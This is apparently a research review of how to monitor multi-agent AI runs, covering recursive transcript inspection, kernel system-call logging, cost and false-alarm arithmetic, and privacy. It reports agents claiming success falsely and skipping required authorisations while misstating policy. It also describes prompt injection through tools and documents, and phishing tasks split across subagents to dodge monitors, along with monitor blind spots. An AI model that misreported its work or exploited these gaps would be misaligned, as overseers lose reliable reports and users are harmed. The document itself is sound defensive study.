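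Checking each skill separately can miss a problem that arises when an agent has several installed. One skill might read private files for a good reason, and another might publish text to a website. *Scan Before You Install* notes that most scanners look at one skill at a time. It reports no known open-source scanner that both checks a new skill by itself and tests whether it becomes dangerous alongside the skills already installed.

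### What the operating system records

The kernel is the core of an operating system. To open a file, start another program or connect to a network, a program has to send the kernel a request, called a system call. A single tool call can lead to thousands of system calls.

Suppose an agent uses a third-party tool to convert a document. The tool returns the converted document, but also opens a file containing the user's passwords and sends them to a server. The transcript shows only a successful conversion, while a record of system calls shows the tool opening the password file and connecting to the server.

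A kernel-level record can also be more trustworthy than a transcript. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that the kernel produces an operating system's audit trail, whereas an agent product stores its transcripts in files that the agent's tools can modify. The kernel-level record has this advantage only if the agent cannot tamper with the recorder or its log. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the kernel, to observe an agent's system calls and network traffic.

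King and colleagues tested how much kernel records add to the evidence that monitors usually have. They recorded 4,047 sessions, each in its own container, in which an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 worked with real tools. Some sessions were ordinary work. In others, the researchers had tampered with one of the tools, planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read, or asked the agent directly to do something harmful. The attacks used fake credentials and never reached real targets. Sessions averaged about 3,500 recorded events.

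Ten detectors, including statistical classifiers and language models, then scored the sessions using three sets of evidence. The application evidence was the user's prompt, the tool descriptions and the agent's transcript. The kernel evidence was the system calls, and the third set combined the two. The researchers compared the detectors by AUROC, the ranking measure that Advani used, on which guessing scores 0.5.

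On types of attack that had appeared in the detectors' training data or examples, all ten did best with the combined evidence. The benefit varied widely by attack, as these averages across the ten detectors show:

| Type of attack | Application evidence | Kernel evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying private data into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
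| Planting instructions in retrieved documents | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

When a tool copied private data into a log, the transcript showed neither the reading nor the copying, so detection from application evidence was little better than guessing. The pattern was reversed for attacks that used instructions in retrieved documents, because they worked by changing text and their system calls looked much like those of ordinary work.

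The harder test used families of attack that the detectors had not encountered. Seven of the ten detectors still did best with the transcript and kernel evidence combined. XGBoost, a statistical classifier, improved from 0.75 with kernel evidence alone to 0.85 with both. The other three did best with kernel evidence alone, and adding the transcript lowered their scores. One of these three, a small language model that the researchers had trained for the task, had the highest score of all, 0.92.

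These results probably understate what a strong monitor could do with a transcript. The statistical classifiers received 29 numbers summarising the application evidence, such as counts of tool calls, instead of the text. The language models were open-weight and not the most capable available. A stronger monitor might close some of the gap on preference manipulation, where the clues are partly in the text, but not on data copied into a log if the transcript contained no trace of the copying.

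The way King and colleagues labelled the sessions may also make the detectors look more accurate than they are. They usually counted a session as malicious only if the attack left a recognisable sign in the application or kernel evidence. When they also counted sessions where the agent had loaded a tampered item but never used it, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.18 for the detectors they rechecked. That is a demanding test because nothing harmful had happened yet, but a security team would want to know about the tampered item before an agent used it.

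Monitoring system calls also requires a detector designed for agents. Falco, a widely used tool for detecting suspicious behaviour on Linux, scored only 0.57 with its default rules. Detectors can also depend on patterns specific to one product. When the researchers tested four detectors on an agent other than Claude Code, three still scored above 0.75, but the fourth fell to 0.66. It relied on the number of temporary files, and the other agent often created none, whereas Claude Code creates them in every session.

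None of these scores gives the false positive rate at a particular alarm threshold, so they don't show how many harmless sessions a reviewer would have to check. Wong and Chen found that recording system calls can also slow an agent down.

When an agent uses subagents, a monitor still has to work out which agent caused each event. King and colleagues gave every session its own container, so they always knew which session an event belonged to, but they didn't try to match events to individual tool calls. Giving each subagent its own container would make it easier to identify the agent responsible for an event.

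### What each check can establish

Reading code, scanning dependencies and observing execution answer different questions about the same program.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | What the visible code would do, including in cases that nobody has tested | What unread packages do, or whether the installed files match the source |
| Scanning dependencies | Which packages and versions are present, and whether they have known vulnerabilities | Whether a package has an unknown flaw, or whether the program uses the vulnerable part |
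| Observing execution | Which files, programs and network connections the code used in that run | What the code would do with other inputs, or whether the user wanted those actions |

Suppose the script in the 150-call run prepares a monthly sales summary and deletes the original records on the last day of the month. One of its packages also sends usage data to an outside server. Someone who read the script would find the deletion but not the package's connection to the server. A test run would reveal that connection, but if it took place on the 10th, it wouldn't trigger the deletion. A dependency scan would list the package but flag it only if someone had already reported a problem with it.

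Observation can also miss code that is packed inside an archive. Java projects often bundle all their packages into one archive, so the system calls in Vangala and Malik's tests showed the program opening a single file. The researchers had to unpack the archive and run the program again to see which packages it loaded.

If the agent writes a script but never runs it, even a complete record of the session won't show how the script behaves when run. The monitor would have to run it in a test container, or the user's system would have to record what happens when the user runs it later. The packages it depends on could change before then, so the user could install different code from what the monitor checked unless the project fixes the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency.

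## How does recursive inspection work, and what does it cost?

In recursive inspection, a reviewer opens each object, finds what it contains or started, and does the same for each of those until a stopping rule applies. The reviewer follows an orchestrator's calls to the subagents' transcripts, then opens the files and code those transcripts mention. The search is simple to program, and a small model can read all six transcripts of the 150-call run for about three cents. It is harder to know whether the search found everything, and paying people to check false alarms can cost far more than the reading.

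### The procedure

```
queue = [final report, transcript that produced it]
seen = {}
while queue is not empty:
    object = next item in queue
    if the stopping rule applies:
        record object as "not opened"; continue
    content, status = fetch(object)
        # status: full, partial, unknown or unreadable
    record status
    if status is "unreadable": continue
    key = (hash of content, how the run used it)
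    if key is in seen:
        link object to the earlier result; continue
    findings = assess(content, user's request, use)
    seen[key] = findings, each with a pointer to its evidence
    for each thing the object started, read, wrote or contains:
        add it to queue, with a link back to object
pass findings and gaps up the links to the final report
```

In the 150-call run, the search would reach 13 objects: the final report, six transcripts, the spreadsheet and its embedded document, and the script and its three packages. This doesn't count other files the agents read.

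A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from an object's content. Identical files have the same hash, and even a small edit almost always changes it. The search can therefore use hashes to skip duplicates, which saves money and prevents it from looping when two agents read each other's files.

The monitor should skip a duplicate only if the run used it in the same way. A customer list may be harmless in a project folder but harmful when attached to an email to a stranger. Identical scripts need similar care because they can load different package versions on different machines. Results for a specific version of a package are better suited to reuse. Once the monitor has read that version, later runs can use the stored result until the security team improves the monitor or learns of a new flaw.

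*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a transcript-analysis tool from the UK AI Security Institute and applies it to a long run of an agent writing a machine-learning paper. The orchestrator made 554 tool calls and started 79 subagents. The run generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in subagents, so a monitor that read only the orchestrator's output would have covered 11% of the tokens.

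The researchers found 922 records of one session reading a file that another had written earlier. A single draft section of the paper accounted for 102 of them. A monitor that followed every link without checking for duplicates could have opened that draft 102 times. A monitor that checked for duplicates by file name alone would have skipped later versions, because agents revise drafts under the same name.

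The status field in the pseudocode matters as much as the findings. If a monitor records unreadable objects as clean, a run will look safer when the monitor can open less of it. An attacker could then hide content by encrypting a file or making it too large for the scanner. The monitor should therefore report unreadable objects at every level above them, along with its findings. If the embedded document in the 150-call run is encrypted, the results for the spreadsheet, the subagent that made it and the whole run are all incomplete. The reviewer should see that the monitor found no problem in 12 objects and could not read the thirteenth.

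Each finding also needs a pointer to the agent, the turn and the tool call it came from. Without one, someone warned about a deleted folder has to search six transcripts for the command that deleted it.

### Finding every subagent

Recursive inspection depends on identifiers that link records. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* explains how they work in the Agents API, a service for running agents. A session contains turns, and each turn belongs to one agent.

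| Identifier | Where it appears | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| Session ID | In every request for a session's records | All the agents in one run |
| `turn_id` | On each command | The command to the turn in which it ran |
| `subagent_id` | On each turn | The turn to the subagent responsible, or to the main agent if the field is empty |

To find out which agent deleted a folder, a monitor takes the `turn_id` from the command, retrieves that turn and reads its `subagent_id`. OpenAI's sample program searches the main agent's turns first, then each subagent's. The lists come in pages of up to 100 entries, with a field that indicates whether more remain. A monitor that ignores this field could mistake the first 100 turns of a long session for the whole session.

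Even with every identifier in place, the content can be incomplete. OpenAI warns that its API does not report whether command output was cut short. A monitor can't tell a complete test log from one missing its last thousand lines, so it should record the output's completeness as "unknown". A developer could fix this by having the harness log the length and hash of each output before anything shortens it. Token counts can also be missing for a turn. OpenAI cautions that this does not mean zero usage, so a monitor shouldn't take a blank count as evidence that a subagent did nothing.

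Software that reads the logs can also lose records. *What the sub-agents are doing, in the line you already read*, a developer's write-up of a viewer for agent transcripts, describes one such bug. When a subagent finishes, the harness writes a completion notice into the transcript of the agent that started it. If that agent is itself a subagent, the notice carries a flag marking it as internal harness traffic. The viewer discarded everything with that flag, so it could never show a second-level subagent as finished. Notices in the top-level transcript had no flag, so the viewer showed first-level subagents correctly.

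The developer fixed this by adding one exception to the filter. A monitoring team could easily miss such a fault, because a test with only one level of subagents would pass.

The viewer also had to distinguish a subagent's launch from its result. When an agent starts a subagent in the background, the tool call returns within seconds with a message that the launch succeeded. In one case the developer traced, the completion notice came four minutes and 26 seconds later. A monitor that mistook the launch message for the result would open the subagent's transcript too early and record a partial transcript as complete. All 60 subagents in two of the developer's sessions ran in the background, so this mistake would have affected all of them.

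A long silence does not reliably show that a subagent has finished either, since one wrote nothing for about ten minutes while still working. The viewer therefore has a separate "unfinished" state for subagents that have no recorded outcome and whose parent process has stopped. But the viewer searches for completion notices only in the loaded part of the transcript, so a subagent that finished long ago can appear unfinished.

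The viewer can list the subagents without reading any transcripts, because a 187-byte file beside each transcript records the subagent's task, parent and depth, and the call that started it. For a session with a 292 MB main transcript, the viewer built the list from a directory listing and 7 kB of these files. In another session, seven of the ten subagents were at the second level, so they did not appear in the main agent's own tool calls.

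A monitor should start with the list of subagents, where one exists, and compare it with the launches it finds in the transcripts. A subagent that appears in only one of them points to a missing record. The list may still not cover everything that ran. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues studied, the 131 sessions that shared files included tasks started by the harness's scheduler. The tool also didn't capture direct messages between agents or file access through some shell commands.

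### Reading together, separately or in layers

Once the monitor has collected the objects, it can put them all in one prompt, score each one separately, or summarise them and then assess the summaries.

A single prompt gives the monitor the best chance of connecting distant events, such as a download by one subagent and its execution by another. But research reviewed in *CORVUS* (2026) suggests that models often underuse information in the middle of a long prompt, and that longer input can reduce performance even when the model retrieves the relevant information perfectly.

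Monitors vary widely in how well they handle long transcripts. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent transcripts of two to 64 turns. Two that were near-perfect on short transcripts did barely better than chance on long ones, and their scores on short transcripts did not predict the drop. An average across the seven would have suggested a gentle decline that none of them showed. A developer who plans to read whole runs in one prompt therefore has to test the chosen monitor on runs of that length.

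Some runs are too long to fit in a model's context window. Most of Anthropic's recent models accept up to a million tokens, according to the company's *Pricing*. The run in *Transect* was about 13 times that size.

Scoring each object separately keeps prompts short and lets the monitor read many objects at once, but it fails when the harm is spread across several of them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an orchestrator that splits a harmful task into pieces and gives each piece to a different subagent. The harm is visible only when the subagents' transcripts are read together. The paper recommends watching the orchestrator's transcript, since it contains every piece as a written task. That should work well when the orchestrator does all the splitting, but less well if a subagent splits its task further, because the orchestrator's transcript won't contain the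 smaller pieces.

A stronger model does not solve this problem when the evidence is outside the transcript it reads. *The Oversight Gap* included single transcripts that contained no information about which of two cases they came from. Accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

Summarising in layers is meant to keep prompts short without losing the connections. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) introduced the method for AI monitoring at Anthropic, adapting earlier research on recursive summaries. Anthropic had just given Claude the ability to operate a computer, and some misuse was visible only across many interactions. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud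 advertisers. A classifier that gives each interaction a single score can't distinguish the two.

A model first summarizes each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens that cover what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. A second prompt then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report with a harm rating and citations to representative interactions. A human reviewer who finds the report worrying reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is important because the citations come from the same model as the report and could be misleading in the same way.

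The summariser also had instructions to flag obvious harm that was not on its list. It caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover.

Anthropic staff compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough to determine harm and 98% complete enough. This is encouraging for a model as old as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 98% still leaves gaps in a large run. If each summary independently had a 2% chance of omitting something critical, there would be an 11% chance that at least one of the six in the 150-call run did so. With 80 transcripts, roughly the number in *Transect*, the chance would be 80%. Sumers and colleagues rated only the first layer this way. They found the combined reports highly reliable in practice but harder to measure.

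*Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) uses a layered monitor in which the first layer reads raw segments of a transcript along with the user's request. Each later layer receives only the previous layer's summaries and combines them into a new summary and suspicion score, so a detail left out of the first summaries can't affect any later layer. The later layers' prompt also doesn't include the user's request. If the user prohibited an action and no summary repeated the prohibition, the final layer could receive a description of the action with nothing to indicate that it was prohibited. Adding the original request to every layer would take little extra compute.

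Summaries can also fail without stopping the system that depends on them. *T1* (2026) reports that this happened while training coding agents that used summaries as memory. In one set of runs, 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed because the requested length didn't match the space available, and the software fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, but the training continued to produce scores. A monitor with the same fault might also keep issuing verdicts, so it should log a failed summary as a gap.

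The layered monitor reads whatever the agents read, including any instructions an attacker has hidden there. If the summariser follows those instructions, it may write a reassuring summary of the object, and the layers above would have no other account of it. Sumers and colleagues withheld their exact prompt to make such attacks harder.

*Transect* keeps more of the original evidence accessible. Its models label each step of a run, and every label links to the source turn. The model labeled each step five times, and for the labels describing research activity, all five answers matched on 81.7% of 580 steps. Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement doesn't make a label correct, since a model can repeat the same mistake. They also regard a missing label as weak evidence that an activity didn't occur. Only two steps received the label for forming hypotheses, but the model could give each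 step only one main label and may have overlooked hypotheses that came up during other work.

Even with the links, the purpose of 558 of the 922 file-access records remained unclear. The built-in labels for subagents are based on what the orchestrator asked them to do, which may differ from what they did. To check, a reviewer has to inspect the next level down.

For most runs, combining three methods looks better than using any one alone: scoring each transcript separately, summarising them all in layers, and letting the final monitor open the original transcript whenever a summary is vague or worrying. No published test appears to compare the three methods on the same nested runs.

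### The cost of reading a run

The cost of inspecting a run is approximately

objects × tokens per object × price per token × passes + storage + human review.

Some designs make many passes, or complete readings, over the same text. Pilditch and colleagues had a model label each step while also showing it up to three steps on either side, so a step could appear in seven prompts. With five repetitions, the model could read that step 35 times for one set of labels.

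The transcripts of the 150-call run total 300,000 tokens if each call and its result take up 2,000, slightly less than the 2,500 that Anthropic gives for an average web page. The orchestrator's transcript is 40,000 tokens, the four subagents' are 50,000 each, and the one at the bottom is 60,000.

Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and $4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. If the monitor reads the six transcripts separately, each falls below that threshold.

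| Method | Tokens read | Input cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 reads everything in one prompt | 300,000 | $2.40 |
| Opus 5.5 reads everything in one prompt | 300,000 | $1.20 |
| Haiku 5.5 reads each transcript separately | 300,000 | $0.03 |
| Haiku reads each transcript, then Opus rereads one subagent's | 350,000 | $0.23 |
| Haiku summarises each transcript in 400 tokens, then Opus reads the summaries | 302,400 | $0.04 |
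| Opus rereads an agent's transcript after each of its calls | 3,950,000 | $15.80 |

The figures exclude the monitor's own output, which usually adds little. A 500-token verdict from Opus costs one cent. Reasoning can cost more because the developer pays for it as output, so 10,000 reasoning tokens would add 20 cents.

The last row is so expensive because the monitor rereads the earlier calls each time the agent makes a new one. Prompt caching, which stores text the model has already processed, would reduce the $15.80 to about $2.23 if the calls came less than five minutes apart. That is still almost twice the price of one reading at the end, but checking at each call could let the monitor stop a harmful action before it happens.

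A cheap first stage makes complete reading affordable. If Haiku reads everything and passes a share f of the text to Opus, the total cost is $0.03 + (f × $1.20). Passing on 10% would cost 15 cents, an eighth of the price of using Opus throughout. Opus never reads what Haiku wrongly filters out, but a team can estimate that loss by sending Opus a random sample of the rejected transcripts.

Files can cost more to read than the transcripts. Anthropic gives 125,000 tokens as the typical length of a research paper in PDF form. If the document embedded in the spreadsheet is that long, it exceeds Haiku's threshold and costs about six cents to read, twice as much as all six transcripts. Splitting it in two would reduce the cost to just over one cent, but a model reading one half might miss a connection with the other.

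The number of objects depends heavily on how many subagents each agent starts, and on how many levels there are. If every agent starts b others, down to d levels below the orchestrator, the number of agents is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d.

The next table assumes that each agent starts four others and produces a transcript of 50,000 tokens.

| Levels below the orchestrator | Agents | Tokens | One reading by Haiku 5.5 | One reading by Opus 5.5 |
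|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50,000 | $0.005 | $0.20 |
| 1 | 5 | 250,000 | $0.03 | $1.00 |
| 2 | 21 | 1.05 million | $0.11 | $4.20 |
| 3 | 85 | 4.25 million | $0.43 | $17.00 |
| 4 | 341 | 17.05 million | $1.71 | $68.20 |

Each additional level roughly quadruples the total inspection work. If every agent also left three files to open, the number of objects to inspect would quadruple again. Real runs are rarely this regular. The 150-call run has four subagents at the first level and only one at the second.

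Large runs can also have many subagents but few levels of delegation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. At 50,000 tokens each, a thousand subagents' transcripts would cost $5 to read with Haiku and $200 with Opus. The subagents' own work would usually cost more, because an agent processes its growing context at every step, while a monitor can read the finished transcript once.

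Developers can pay less if they accept some delay. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, eligible background requests cost 30% less if the developer allows two hours for completion, and 40% less for eight hours. Developers can use these discounts for overnight reviews, but not for checks that must approve an action before it happens.

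Depth adds delay when a monitor has to open one object to find the next. At 20 seconds per object, three nested archives take at least a minute, even with many copies of the monitor running. If the monitor has a list of subagents, it can avoid this delay for transcripts by opening them all at once.

Storing text costs little. The transcripts in the 150-call run would take up about 1.2 MB. At OpenAI's price of $0.10 per gigabyte per day for searchable files, keeping them for 30 days would cost less than half a cent. Keeping the 292 MB transcript from the viewer's write-up for the same period would cost a little under 90 cents.

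### False alarms and human review

Reading more calls creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a monitor flags each harmless call with probability q, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless calls is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The table uses q = 0.4%, the false-alarm rate for Claude Code's auto mode in Anthropic's March test.

| Harmless calls in the run | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number of false alarms |
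|---|---|---|
| 20 (the orchestrator in the 150-call run) | 8% | 0.08 |
| 150 (the whole run) | 45% | 0.6 |
| 554 (the orchestrator in *Transect*) | 89% | 2.2 |
| 8,525 (the 341 agents above, with 25 calls each) | Almost 100% | 34 |

The monitor would therefore raise an alarm in nearly half of all harmless runs the size of the example, even though its false-alarm rate per call is low. To keep that share to 1%, it could wrongly flag only about one call in 15,000.

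In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. A monitor that misunderstands an unusual command will probably flag it every time an agent repeats it. The false alarms would then be concentrated in fewer runs, so less than 45% of runs would have one, but the average would still be 0.6 per run. Grouping repeated alarms would let a reviewer dismiss them together.

Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm and costs $60 an hour. Human review would cost an average of $3 per harmless 150-call run, 100 times the cost of having Haiku read it. A company with 1,000 such runs a day would spend 50 hours a day checking 600 false alarms. Under these assumptions, a monitor that costs ten times as much to run as Haiku would pay for itself if it prevented one false alarm in ten.

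Judging whole transcripts instead of single calls would reduce the number of verdicts from 150 to six. At the same error rate, only 2.4% of harmless runs would cause an alarm. But a longer transcript contains more that the monitor could misclassify, so the error rate per verdict would probably be higher. A second filter can remove many false alarms, but it may discard real alarms too, as Anthropic's offline system shows.

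### Pulling a transcript into the main context

Inspecting subagents can add a lot of text to the orchestrator's own conversation, although the orchestrator may seem a convenient inspector because it already knows the task. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a Claude Code session with four subagents in which the orchestrator suggested checking on them and Garg agreed. The tool returned one subagent's full raw transcript instead of a short status report, which added tens of thousands of tokens to the main conversation. A second check did the same.

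Those tokens stayed in the conversation, so the model reprocessed them at every later turn. When Garg asked the orchestrator to review the session, it ranked these checks above the four subagents' duplicated work in token use. Garg had no token counts for individual calls and treats the ranking as unproven, but is sure that the imports happened and that they added a large, avoidable amount of token use.

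At current prices, if an orchestrator running Opus 5.5 imports a 50,000-token transcript and then makes 40 more requests, the import costs about 65 cents with caching and about $8.20 without it. A separate Haiku monitor could read the same transcript once for about half a cent.

Garg was more concerned about the effect on the orchestrator's work. Irrelevant text makes it harder for a model to pick out what matters, even when its context has plenty of room left. Garg now tells the orchestrator not to fetch a full transcript to answer a simple question. The orchestrator could answer some of those questions from the small files that the transcript viewer uses. When a transcript does need inspection, a separate monitor can read all of it and return only its findings, with pointers to the evidence.

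### The privacy cost of full logs

A monitor can open an old transcript only if someone has kept it. Full logs contain everything the agents read, which may include medical records, legal advice or a customer's source code. They can also contain private material that a subagent opened but left out of its summary, so the user never saw it.

Many business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the AI company doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses. This limits what a monitor can do. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing safety checks for these customers assess each interaction individually, but some serious risks may become visible only across several.

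Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period with Claude Fable 5. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts, so the company needs to keep records long enough to connect them. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use the models with this requirement. Some would have had to notify all their own customers and change their contracts. Others must follow rules about who may see certain information, which would rule out review by Anthropic's staff.

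Anthropic lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Its automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but the customer pays the cloud provider to store and move the data. The customer also pays for the human review, which could cost more than the storage and transfer if false alarms are common.

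OpenAI is testing a different arrangement called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. This protects more of the customer's data, but OpenAI reviewers who receive only the signal have no transcript to check it against.

Replacing full logs with summaries wouldn't remove the privacy problem either. A summary can reveal a diagnosis or a planned merger in one sentence, and Anthropic applied the same access controls to its summaries as to the original conversations. Deleting the originals would also break the summaries' pointers to them.

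## What does deeper inspection catch that reading the top layer misses?

The clearest way to find out what deeper inspection catches is to give monitors the same cases and change only how much they can see. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in business settings, describes a design in which two evaluators judge whether the same action would break a company's policy. Both see the full action, but only one sees the steps that led to it, so any difference in what they catch comes from the history.

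A monitor can look below the final output by reading an agent's whole transcript, reading several agents' transcripts together, or comparing the agents' records with the actual state of the system. These methods catch different problems, and there is much less evidence for reading transcripts together than for the other two.

### The final output against the full transcript

In the most direct comparison, Advani trained a simple text classifier to separate false successes from real ones in the simulated customer-service runs described earlier, and varied which part of each transcript the classifier received.

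| Text the classifier received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Closing message only | 0.934 |
| Everything except the closing message | 0.924 |
| Full transcript | 0.932 |

The earlier messages and tool results were almost as informative as the closing message, but combining them with the closing message didn't help. The comparison favours the closing message because Advani used that message's wording to decide which failed runs counted as false successes. A classifier that looks for telltale words also can't follow a sequence of events.

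Language models can, at least in principle, use what lies below an agent's final message to judge its work. Advani gave five models different versions of the same transcripts and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Their average AUROC was 0.53 with the full transcript, 0.56 without the closing message, and 0.54 with only the user's requests and the tool outputs, all little better than guessing. Each comparison used only about 200 runs, so these small differences could be due to chance. Newer models can probably get more from a transcript, as Yang and colleagues' claim-checking detector did.

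The transcript matters more when an agent gets the right result by the wrong method. An agent that skips a required authorisation and then makes the correct refund leaves the database in the same state as one that followed every rule. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for such cases, which they call corrupt successes, among successful runs on an earlier version of the same customer-service benchmark.

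A judge model, GPT-5, received the company's policy, the details of the task and the whole transcript. It checked whether the agent

- followed the policy and described it correctly
- did what it claimed to have done
- reported data accurately
- respected the customer's stated preferences and answered their questions.

A success counted as corrupt if it failed any check. Across three models, between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt. The effect on reliability was even larger. The share of tasks on which a model succeeded in all four attempts was 18% to 58% before the checks and 2% to 24% after them, depending on the model and the type of task.

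Some of these agents reached the result by a permitted route but told the customer something false about the policy. GPT-5 was also one of the three models under test, and Advani's results give reason to be cautious about any model's verdict on a whole transcript. Cao and colleagues analysed 131 cases by hand and found faults in the benchmark too, including tasks whose definitions left out legitimate ways to complete them. The range is therefore a rough estimate.

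*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher rate from another automated checker. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. But one common violation, writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, didn't necessarily affect the outcome. It occurred in 128 of 140 transcripts. To measure what deeper reading is worth, a monitoring team should count skipped authorisations separately from breaches like this one.

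Vaid's experiments with faulty tests give better-controlled evidence. A reviewer that read the code rejected almost all the cheats that the automatic check had accepted.

### One message against the conversation so far

A monitor can read messages one at a time, which takes little compute but leaves out the context. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, from October 2026, measures the effect of that missing context with about 6,200 simulated transcripts. They cover misuse in which users split a harmful goal into requests that look innocent separately, and misuse in which agents follow instructions hidden in tool results.

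One of the split tasks is 72 messages long. The user asks the agent to find a company's staff portal, draft an email in the style of an IT department and open an email account. The user then has it send the email to employees, save their replies, log in with the passwords in them and email the stolen data to an outside address. The first few requests could come from someone in the company's IT team.

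The table compares two monitors that used the same model, Gemma 4, to judge the agent's current action. One read only the current message, and the other read the whole conversation up to that point. The researchers set both monitors to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| Result | Current message only | Conversation so far |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful split tasks caught | 78.4% | 94.3% |
| Cases of following hidden instructions caught | 81.5% | 99.7% |
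| Split tasks with a well-timed first alarm | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Hidden-instruction cases with a well-timed first alarm | 62.4% | 94.9% |

When the monitor could read the conversation, it missed about a quarter as many split tasks and hardly any of the hidden-instruction cases. This is good evidence that context helps the monitor judge a specific action.

The monitor that read single messages still did fairly well, probably because the agents often did something plainly harmful on the way to the final goal, such as sending the fake IT email. Context would probably have mattered more if every step had looked innocent.

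The timing results are less encouraging. An alarm counted as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it executed the overall goal. For split tasks, nearly all the badly timed alarms were early. The researchers found that these often concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm, so a monitor that stopped the agent at those steps could interrupt legitimate work. These results are somewhat generous, because the researchers chose the best sensitivity setting after seeing the results. When they fixed the setting in advance, the share of well-timed alarms on split tasks fell by an average of about 12 percentage points.

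Monitors seem to have raised some alarms in response to the user's requests more than to the agent's actions. The researchers copied the harmful transcripts and edited each copy so that the agent refused at the point where it had originally started to do harm. With most of the models they tried as monitors, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies.

Gemma 4 also wrote the agents' messages and invented the tool outputs, so real transcripts could be harder or easier to judge. Another model marked the message where harm began in the split tasks. A second model marked 40 of the same transcripts and chose the same message 67.5% of the time.

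### Several transcripts read together

An orchestrator can also split a harmful task among subagents. In the email example, it could ask one to collect staff addresses, another to write an IT notice and a third to open an email account. None of the three transcripts would contain the whole plan.

The appendix of *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* likens a monitor that reads the subagents' transcripts separately to one that reads a conversation one message at a time. Joining the transcripts in chronological order would give the monitor the equivalent of the full conversation.

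The researchers argue this point but did not test it. Every transcript in the benchmark follows a single agent, so the improvement from 78.4% to 94.3% can't be used to estimate the effect of joining transcripts.

The gain could be smaller, because a subagent's transcript contains far more than one message. It may include the file the subagent read or the website where it opened the account, and these could reveal the plan. The gain could be larger if the orchestrator gave each subagent only the details it needed. The joined transcript would also be much longer, and in the 150-call run a monitor would have to find the connection in 300,000 tokens.

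A proper test would give monitors the same set of nested runs in three forms: each transcript separately, the orchestrator's transcript alone, and all of them joined. Reading only the orchestrator's transcript might provide most of the benefit with a fraction of the reading. The test would also need harmless runs with similar subtasks, because a subtask such as writing an IT notice to a company's staff can be legitimate.

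### Agents' records against the actual state

A complete transcript can still give the wrong impression of what happened. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order food. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. The participant could have caught the error by glancing at the cart, but not by reading the log more carefully.

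In Advani's experiments on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, such checks contradicted 616 claims of success, while 8,146 runs really succeeded. At least about 7% of all claims of success were therefore false, and the share was higher if some successful runs ended without such a claim.

Advani repeated the study with AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. At the end of a run, the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database, and separate tests check whether the apps changed as required. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a usable status.

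The percentage is a share of failed runs, not all runs, and it excludes agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished, since their status carried no information. The models were old, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so current agents may behave differently. The method is more useful than the percentage because neither the agent's claim nor the test result depends on anyone's reading of the agent's prose.

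In many of the false successes, the agent looked things up, sometimes repeatedly, and then declared the task complete without having changed anything. Advani gave three language models the sequences of calls and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The best AUROC was 0.54, even though that model had been told that reading alone can't complete a task that requires a change. A simple classifier trained on the same kind of call sequences reached 0.95.

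A monitoring team could use such classifiers to decide which runs to check against the real system. In the customer-service benchmark, flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language-model judge. Half of the flagged runs were false alarms, which is acceptable if the next step is a quick database query. But the classifier depends on the vocabulary of each domain. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7.

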